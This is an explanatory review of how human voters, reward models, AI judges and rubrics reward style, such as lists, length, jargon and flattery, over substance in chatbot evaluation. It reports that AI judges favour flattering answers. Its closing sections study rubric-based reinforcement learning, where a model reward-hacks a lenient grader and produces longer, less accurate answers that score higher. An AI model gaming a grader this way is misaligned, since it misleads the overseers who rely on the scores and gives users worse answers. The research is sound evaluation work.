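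The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it towards mainstream replies, which some speakers may want. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used mainstream English. Speakers who prefer mainstream replies may still want the model to understand their questions equally well in either variety. Mire and colleagues argue that speakers of the dialect should have the power to decide how such systems treat it.

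Mire and colleagues tested finished reward models and did not observe the raters, so their experiments don't show where the bias came from. African American Language is rare in the datasets that developers use to train reward models, and they think this could explain part of the bias. They also note that non-speakers often perceive it as offensive, which could influence the labels they give.

### What professionals reward

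Expert raters can catch mistakes that other people miss, but they also care about presentation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which AI models do tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. For 220 of these tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation ranked work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. When the graders explained their choices, they often mentioned structure, style and format as well as correctness.

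Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. The professionals judged 47.6% of its work to be at least as good as the human expert's. Claude stood out for document formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, which included following instructions and calculating correctly. When Claude's work lost to the human's, it was most often because Claude hadn't followed instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

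Presentation therefore helped a model to first place even though a rival was more accurate. The experts may well have been right to care, since layout is part of what a client pays for in work like this. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers called egregious formatting errors. Someone who needs slides for a meeting can't use a deck with text running off the page.

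Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 long instructions for checking its work. The model had to turn each page into an image, inspect the result and avoid emojis and unnecessary text. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also included checks on correctness, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

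The comparison is an imperfect test of style for other reasons too. The researchers ran Claude through its own user interface so that it could use a feature for creating files, while GPT-5 had different tools. The anonymity was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

The professionals also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 71%, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders who flipped coins would score 50%. When other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead. Taste or mistakes evidently affect experts' ratings a good deal. No lay raters judged the same work, so GDPval can't show how much their ranking would have differed.

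### Are users the right judges?

One argument for open votes is that the answers are for users, who know why they asked, how much they already understand and where they are reading. An expert has to guess these things. In August and colleagues' study of research summaries, for example, a panel of specialists would have missed how plain language helped newcomers. Written guidelines don't solve this either, because they give the company that writes them more control over what counts as good.

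The argument against is that people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks about a rash can tell whether the reply is kind and easy to follow, but usually can't tell whether the diagnosis is right. Telling raters to check doesn't solve this, since the crowdworkers who missed so many errors in assertive answers had been told to look facts up. Rare but serious mistakes make the problem worse. Experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses in GDPval as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A head-to-head ranking counts such a failure as one loss, the same as usable work that is slightly worse than the human's, and a voter who doesn't notice the mistake might even choose the answer that contains it.

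Defenders of open votes can rightly reply that users are able to check many things, by running the code or following the recipe, and that some know the subject better than a hired rater. But this helps only if they check before they vote. Arena users choose while both answers are on the screen, before they have cooked the dish.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a rater can observe when choosing. Users are the best judges of whether an explanation was clear to them or its tone was irritating. On a drug dose, a pharmacist or a reliable reference book should count for more than any number of votes from people who can't check it. In an open vote, the same person judges both clarity and accuracy but gives only one answer. Wu and Aji's method of separate ratings would let users judge clarity and experts judge accuracy. Someone would still have to decide how much each rating counts, as OpenAI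 did when it ranked its criteria for InstructGPT.

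## Do AI judges reward the same style as people?

AI judges cost far less than human experts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paid about a tenth of a cent per verdict for a small Google model and a cent and a half for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. But if a judge rewards a different style than people do, it can give first place to a model that few readers would have chosen.

### From a prompt to a win rate

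An evaluator sets up an AI judge by writing it a prompt. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a user's question and two answers, and asked it which answer was better, with "Response 1", "Response 2" or "Tie" as the possible verdicts. Like Arena's voting page, their prompt gives no criteria, so the judge's training determines how much a bulleted list or a compliment counts.

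This prompt asks for a brief justification after the verdict, but a language model writes its text in order, so the justification can't change the verdict. Some evaluators therefore tell the judge to analyse both answers step by step before it decides. Others add a rubric, such as Soumik's, which marks accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. The judge still names the winner separately, and can choose the answer with the lower total. To guard against a preference for whichever answer comes first, an evaluator can also ask twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

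The verdicts then become a win rate. Suppose a judge compares the two egg models on 100 prompts and picks the formatted answer 70 times, picks the plain one 20 times, and declares a tie 10 times. If each tie counts as half a win, the formatted model has a win rate of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, which is a lead of 191 points on Arena's scale.

AI judges became popular after the 2023 MT-bench study found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time. That figure includes comparisons between answers of very different quality, and a judge can agree with people on those while preferring a different style. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues soon raised doubts in *Style Outweighs Substance*, their paper on how AI judges fail in benchmarks. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite it when warning that such judges can distort comparisons and push developers towards surface qualities. To find out whether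 people share these preferences, researchers have to show people and models the same pairs of answers.

### Adding length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features. Their example question is about the health benefits of exercise. The structured version of the answer numbers the benefits, and the flattering one begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The version with jargon replaces healthy blood pressure with "hemodynamic homeostasis." The vague version lists many general benefits without explaining any of them.

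GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer to each question, rewrote it to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, and this method exposes both versions to such changes.

The method is not perfect. In the length test, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but its longer answer about exercise adds jogging, 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone. In the structure test, the published prompt for the second rewrite is a copy of the one that removes flattery. This is probably a misprint, but if GPT-4o did receive that prompt, the test didn't compare what it was meant to.

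The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Arena. For flattery, the researchers generated questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. Most were Prolific workers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI tasks. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs, because those questions needed expertise.

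The researchers calculated two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the added feature, and it can be compared with the same share for people. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of the three people. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on every pair. This would happen if people chose the flattering answer in 50 pairs out of 100 and the model chose it only in the other 50.

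Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features.

| Added feature | People chose it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
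| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |

Reward models came closest to people on structure, where their miscalibration was about 15%, compared with more than 50% on vagueness and jargon. They also usually scored the longer answer higher, although people usually rejected it.

The AI judges differed from people most clearly on flattery. They chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. At 80%, a model that flattered its users would gain 241 points over an equally good but neutral rival in a ranking by these judges, but nothing in a ranking by these people. The AI judges also preferred longer and vaguer answers more often than people did.

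### How much of the disagreement is noise?

People often disagreed with one another about the same pairs, so the 39.4% is not simply a rate of mistakes. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 when all three people chose the same answer and two thirds when only two did, leaving out pairs without a clear winner. Agreement averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. The human majority on any one pair was therefore close to random for these two features, and no model could have matched it reliably. Agreement was higher for structure, at 80.7%, and for vagueness, at 85.7%.

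Overall rates are more informative here because random choices on single pairs tend to cancel out. The AI judges strongly preferred flattery, while people had no consistent preference for it. Noise in the human votes can't explain that difference.

On structure, the reward models disagreed with people only a little less often than they would have if their exceptions were unrelated. If people and a reward model each chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, unrelated exceptions would make them disagree in 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or about 19%, of cases. The reward models had learned that people usually like structure, but the test is weak evidence that they could predict the exceptions. For jargon, the same calculation gives 49% disagreement, and the reward models did no better than that.

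### From training labels to a taste for lists

The reward models probably learned some of these preferences from their training data. All four were trained on the same collection of preference pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of them. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was labelled as the preferred one 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

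These labels don't prove that annotators liked lists or technical words for their own sake, because the training pairs could also differ in content. The structured answers may have been more complete, for example. A reward model receives only the text and the label, so it can learn to reward the list when the annotator was rewarding the completeness. In the rewritten pairs, where style was mostly separated from content, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

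Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer and the label unchanged. A reward model that had learned to reward jargon would now be trained on hundreds of answers that had jargon and still lost. Between 500 and 1,000 counterexamples were enough for each feature, though for structure and jargon they also added some ordinary Arena conversations.

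After this extra training, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between the models and people fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Most of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness, where it fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. It fell by 3.4 points for length, which could easily be chance. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, but these increases could also be chance.

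The design of the counterexamples suggests why the method didn't help with structure. Every counterexample shows the feature in a losing answer, so the model learns to score lists lower in general, with no examples where a list helped. That is useful when the model rewards a feature that people dislike. But people in this study favored structure about as much as the reward models did, so there was nothing to correct. A developer using this method first needs to know what people prefer, and the training labels are a poor guide to that.

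### Thirty pairs with and without markdown

Soumik tested how AI judges respond to formatting, using 50 pairs of answers with the same content. One answer in each pair was in plain prose and the other was in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullets and bold text. Five judges saw each pair in both orders. Soumik and one volunteer then read 30 of the pairs with the formatting displayed and chose the version they would rather read and use.

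| Reader | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people together | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown far more often than the two people did. Llama's 73% understates its preference, because it chose prose only once and called the other cases ties. GPT-4o was the exception, choosing markdown in 57% of the cases it didn't call a tie, the same rate as the people.

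The human evidence in this comparison is very limited. One of the two readers was the author, who knew what the test was for, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what coin flips would produce. A second volunteer picked the first answer all 30 times, and Soumik excluded those votes. The margin of error of ±13 points accounts for the small number of verdicts, but not for the possibility that these two readers were unusual.

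Other people may like formatting much more. Participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose structured answers roughly nine times out of ten. The researchers had told them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which may have made them favour a tidy layout. GPT-4o's structured rewrites may also have organised the content better, while Soumik's pairs changed only the presentation. If people really do prefer formatting about 90% of the time, the Gemini and Claude judges would roughly match them, and GPT-4o would favour it less than people do.

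The judges' preference for markdown also depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude chose each version half the time and GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik suggests the judges may be responding to a real benefit, since headings and code blocks help more with technical material than with a story. Thirty pairs are too few to check whether people make the same distinction.

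### Which prompts helped

Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown most consistently. Across all 50 pairs, markdown's lead over prose fell from 68 to 49 percentage points for Claude and from 76 to 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a strong preference remained. Soumik also recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tested neither.

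The same instruction made some judges prefer longer answers. Soumik had created pairs in which one answer was the other padded with extra words but no new facts. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o had almost no preference and Claude slightly favoured the short answer. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o favoured the longer answer by 26 points and Claude by 6. This may be because longer answers give a judge more to mention when it has to write an analysis.

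A prompt can also make a judge agree with people more often without correcting its style preferences. Soumik combined the rubric, the reasoning and the reversed order in one method and tested it on 400 MT-bench pairs with human labels. Claude's agreement with people rose from 58% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people about as often as before. With this method, however, markdown's lead with Claude grew slightly, from 68 to 73 points.

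Reversing the order lowered agreement for all five judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. It turned some correct verdicts into ties, and the largest drop in agreement was 11 points, for GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement on the same pairs from 74% to 87%, so it seems the safer choice when an evaluator worries about polished but wrong answers, as long as the answers are of similar length.

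### Length in writing and in speech

AI judges no longer always favour longer answers. On Soumik's padded pairs with the basic prompt, the longer answer led by 44 points with Llama, 40 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but trailed by 4 points with GPT-4o and 12 with Claude. When Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude could apparently tell padding from content, at least until the prompt asked them for a longer analysis.

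*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI judges voted on spoken answers from voice assistants. Among people, the longer answer, measured in seconds, had a vote share 12.9 percentage points higher than the shorter one. The gap was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, the judge with the strongest preference for longer answers. It was 14.2 points for GPT-4o Realtime and only 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

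Du and colleagues' results don't show that AI judges overvalue length compared with people, although the paper concludes that they do. People chose the longer answer 56.5% of the time (95% interval 53.6% to 59.3%), and Qwen-Omni-Turbo did so 58.6% of the time (56.7% to 60.6%). Only Gemini clearly differed from people, and its preference for longer answers was weaker. Nobody had padded the answers, so part of the preference may have been for the extra information. That would explain why people leaned towards longer answers here but rejected them in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o had lengthened the text.

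When the AI judges listened to recordings of speech, their scores for non-verbal qualities had almost no correlation with people's. The correlation was often above 0.85 when the judges read transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]". An AI judge listening to a voice model would therefore give it little credit for sounding warm unless a transcript described its tone.

The AI judges also ranked real people's replies lower than human voters did. Du and colleagues included spoken replies from humans alongside those from the ten voice models. Voters placed the human replies fifth out of eleven, while the three AI judges placed them ninth, tenth and last. The scores were close, so the exact places mean little, but all three judges differed from the voters in the same direction.

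### When style is what the judge has to assess

In most of these tests, a good judge would give style little weight, but style is a large part of what readers want from a poem or an advertisement. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench for such cases. It has 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, from genres such as fiction, poetry, scripts and promotional writing. They filtered out texts with factual or serious grammatical errors. Trained experts scored the rest from 0 to 3, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three experts agreed on the better text.

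Fourteen AI judges then chose between the texts based on creativity, style and emotional resonance. On average, they agreed with the experts 53.9% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The best judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% in English. OpenAI's o3, a model built for long reasoning, agreed with them 48.1% of the time in English and 42% in Chinese.

One small reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses, matched the experts' labels 81.8% of the time in English, so the labels were not simply random. The paper's summary presents this figure as if it applied to all such models, but the three that the researchers tested averaged about 65% across the two languages. Models that favour longer texts may have had an advantage. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. A few very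 long winners account for much of that gap, since the medians were 962 and 792.

The results for separate genres suggest that the judges were not guessing, even though their overall average was near 50%. On English poetry, all fourteen judges agreed with the experts at least half the time, averaging 65%. On English scripts, thirteen of the fourteen agreed less than half the time, averaging 32% across all fourteen. On Chinese promotional writing, all fourteen fell below half, averaging 38%. The percentages imply only about two dozen script pairs, but well over a hundred promotional ones. Guessing would not produce such consistent disagreement, so the judges seem to share a taste in these two genres that is roughly the opposite of the experts'.

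Ying and colleagues did not measure which features the judges preferred, but the experts' instructions may explain why the judges and experts disagreed. The experts were told to give only 1 out of 3 to a text that follows a rigid template, such as one with a subheading at the start of every paragraph. A judge that likes such structure would often choose the text that the experts had marked down. Some of the disagreement is therefore between a trained panel and judges that had only a short prompt and never saw these instructions. Ordinary readers might not have agreed with the instructions either.

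*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between language models and a much broader public, the users of online forums. The study ranked 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit by votes, comparing each with other answers to the same question. It also asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. The real answers that got more votes tended to have more emotion and memorable wording, and slightly less explicit reasoning.

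The researchers then trained a program to predict popularity from the models' answers and applied it to real forum answers. It picked the right level about 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four levels. This experiment measured what models write when they aim for votes, and a model might judge differently from how it writes. Forum votes also depend on who wrote the answer and who saw it. But the answers that models wrote to be popular were complete and fully argued, much like the text many AI judges reward.

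### Exaggeration, agreement and inversion

An AI judge can exaggerate a human preference even if it has learned that preference correctly. Suppose that 57 out of 100 readers prefer markdown when two answers are otherwise equal. A judge that always picks the answer most readers would prefer will then choose markdown every time. On Arena's scale, a 57% share corresponds to a 49-point lead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% would correspond to 604 points. The same exaggeration occurs when an evaluator counts which answer a reward model scores higher. If labels favour structured answers 65.5% of the time, a reward model that fits them well adds about 0.64 to a structured answer's score, so the structured answer wins every pair that is otherwise equal.

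Evaluators could avoid this kind of exaggeration by averaging the probabilities the judge assigns to each answer winning. This change would matter most for models of similar quality, where a small advantage in style decides many verdicts. Du and colleagues found that AI judges agreed well with people when one voice model was much better than the other, and much less when the two were close.

Recording a judge's probabilities would not help when it prefers the opposite of what people prefer. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people chose the padded answers only about a third of the time, so a judge that had learned their preference would have picked the shorter answer in nearly every pair. The reward models picked the longer one 60% of the time. They may have learned to prefer length from ordinary answers, where longer answers often contain more information, and then applied that preference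 to padded ones. Something similar may have happened with scripts and promotional writing, if the judges learned to prefer order from technical answers and applied that preference to texts where experts wanted surprise.

AI judges and people are most likely to agree on a feature when it helps readers in the test for the same reason that it helped them in the training data. For example, a complete answer is usually better than one that stops partway, and every judge that Soumik tested preferred complete answers. But agreement on one feature doesn't reliably predict agreement on another. GPT-4o matched Soumik's two readers on markdown, but it was one of three judges that chose flattery far more often than people did. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different preferences. To find out which of a new judge's preferences need correcting before using it, an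 evaluator could have the ranking's intended readers judge a few hundred pairs that differ only in style.

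## How does a rubric turn style into points?

A rubric lists in advance what an AI judge should give points for. But whoever writes it can still reward style, either openly, by giving a point for using headings, or unintentionally, by giving a point for each thing an answer mentions.

### Five criteria and two answers

A criterion's weight is positive for something the answer should do and can be negative for something it shouldn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the grader's verdicts like this:

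score = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

The formula ignores minus signs, so a criterion weighted −4 adds 4 points when the answer avoids the fault.

Suppose a patient describes some symptoms and asks what is wrong. A short answer gives only the correct diagnosis. A long answer gives the same diagnosis, adds a second possible cause, recommends seeing a doctor and sets everything out in a list. It also gives the wrong dose for a medicine.

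| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the diagnosis | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions a second cause | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses a list | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a false dose | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total out of 15 | | 9 | 11 |

The short answer scores 9/15, or 0.60, and the long one scores 11/15, or 0.73. The long answer loses 4 points for the false dose but gains 6 for its three additions, so it ranks higher despite being dangerous. Reversing the order would take a penalty above 6 points. At −7, the short answer would score 12/18, or 0.67, and the long one 11/18, or 0.61.

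The rubric doesn't deduct points for errors that its author didn't foresee. If the long answer gave the right dose but invented a drug interaction, it would score 15 out of 15. A blank page would score 4 out of 15, or 0.27, because it contains no false dose.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, a test that Arora, Wei and colleagues published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. Physicians wrote the rubrics' criteria. An AI model does the grading, and Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4.1.

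HealthBench instead adds up the points for every criterion met, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points. The short answer in the example would score 5/11, or 0.45, and the long one (11 − 4)/11, or 0.64. The long answer still scores higher, but the blank page now scores zero.

HealthBench also groups its criteria by quality, with separate results for accuracy, completeness, awareness of context and communication. Wu and Aji also rate qualities separately, but HealthBench's overall score combines them. When Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model sort the criteria by what they check, style and communication accounted for 8.6% of the weight. One of these criteria concerns readers with low health literacy, so points for style can favour plain wording over decoration.

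### Points for form and points for coverage

Other rubrics are much more specific about form. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints one for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. A single sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Some require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two technical names for the injury must each appear at least twice. Another rubric, for a question about rolling a die, requires at least four numbered sections with headings.

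All of these criteria score style openly, so a developer who disagrees with them can find and delete them. The elbow rubric also has one criterion for a brief, direct statement of the age range and another for leaving out treatment and diagnosis. A long answer could open with the brief statement and still earn the points for the list and the extra section.

Most of the remaining criteria require facts, such as the age at which the injury peaks, the age after which it becomes rare and the reason older children are less vulnerable. None of them mentions length, but a rubric like this rewards it indirectly, because an answer needs several sentences to meet them all.

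Coverage is partly a matter of substance, because extra facts can be useful. A worried parent may be glad to learn that the injury is rare after the age of seven. But whoever writes the rubric has to guess which extra facts readers want, and a reader who wanted only the age range doesn't benefit from the rest. Both rubrics come from RubricHub, a large collection of AI-generated rubrics. Its medical rubrics have 8 to 67 criteria, about 30 on average, so an answer that meets them all can be very long even when the question is simple.

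### Why developers train on rubrics

A reward model scores an answer with a number but no explanation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) names two advantages of rubrics over such scores. People can read the criteria behind a score and change what earns credit. If a model starts adding needless disclaimers, its developer can look for the criterion responsible and rewrite it.

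Rubrics can also produce better models, at least by some measures. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, gets a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. A larger AI model had used a reference answer to help it write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the training favoured answers that scored above the average for that prompt.

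Compared with training on plain marks from 1 to 10, the best rubric method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effects of the rubric and the reference answer, using 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What guided the grader in training | HealthBench score |
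|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, and an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Rubrics written by AI models did about as well as those written by physicians. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

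In the most successful method, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up points. The benefit may therefore come mainly from telling the grader what to look for. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to write in the style this grader scores highly would have kept its advantage there. The GPQA-Diamond result is safer evidence, because a polished explanation does not raise the score on a multiple-choice question.

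In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. The model looked at answers of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail and turned these into weighted yes-or-no questions. A grader scored each item from 0 to 100, and small programs helped check exact requirements, such as how often a letter appears. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting preference pairs.

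"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" tested several training methods, and only checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests whether answers follow detailed instructions, checklists raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, raised it to 82.0 but lowered the average on IFEval, another instruction test, from 77.3 to 76.0. However, Skywork beat checklists by a wide margin on the more conversational AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Checklists seem most useful when the request itself spells out what a good answer needs.

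### A cheap grader and a better one

A model trained on a rubric for long enough may learn to satisfy the grader without satisfying the criteria. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal and two others who co-wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how often this happens.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each field, they ran the training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. With 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data, each medical run required grading about a million answers, which is why developers often choose a cheap grader.

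A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the grading but played no part in the training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. In science, it gave undeserved credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld credit on 4.4%.

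This generosity mattered more as training went on. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger versions of Qwen, with twice and more than four times as many parameters, showed the same rise with the weak grader.

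Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of error. The examples in this table are invented.

| Grading error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a diagnosis and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the diagnosis |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about driving, and the answer says only that the drug causes drowsiness |
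| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the maximum dose, and the answer discusses dosing in general |

The grading instructions told graders to give no credit if any part of a criterion was missing. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly the same. All three kinds favour a passage that sounds as if it covers the subject. A broad, fluent answer gives a lenient grader more chances to find something close enough to the criterion, which is another way style can earn points that the rubric doesn't offer.

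HealthBench provides a separate check on the medical runs, with new prompts, physicians' criteria and a different grader. The original model scored 0.214. Training with the weak grader raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's figure of 25% doesn't match its own scores.) With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weak grader therefore still improved the model's HealthBench score, though stopping earlier would have improved it more.

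The panel's marks can be wrong, so the researchers compared them and the two graders' marks with those of medical and science experts on answers from two versions of GPT-4. On a measure where 100 is a perfect match, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong grader about 80 and the weak grader 75 to 76. The strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, and the weak grader slightly less well. The comparison did not include answers from a model that has learned to exploit the grader, where the gap might be wider.

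Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak grader's score couldn't be used this way because it kept rising to the end of training, or almost to the end.

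The original medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training never raised the score without the rubric to 0.75. Much of a rubric score therefore depends on having information about which points the rubric's author had in mind, not only on medical knowledge.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A better grader can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model they had trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. (The paper's table of 432 prompts without ties gives 86.3% and 82.2%. It doesn't explain the difference, but ties may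 account for it.)

The judges without the rubric also marked several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In the science run with the strong grader, the trained model did better but still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

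Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is the rubrics' balance between criteria that give credit for including something (presence-based) and criteria that give credit for avoiding a fault (absence-based). They had an AI model classify 12,956 criteria, and the presence-based ones had 90.2% of the weight, compared with 76.1% in HealthBench. None of the training rubrics used negative weights, so even the absence-based criteria added points when met, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

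| What the criterion checks | Share of weight in HealthBench | Share of weight in training rubrics | Credit earned before training | Credit earned after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts are present | 48.9% | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety advice is present | 18.6% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Good style is present | 8.6% | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Faults are absent | 22.5% | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

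Multiplying each gain by its share of the weight shows where the higher scores came from. About three quarters came from including more facts and about a fifth from safety advice, such as telling the reader to see a doctor. Only about 5% came from the criteria explicitly about style (lists and clear language), so removing them would have left nearly all the reward for longer answers in place.

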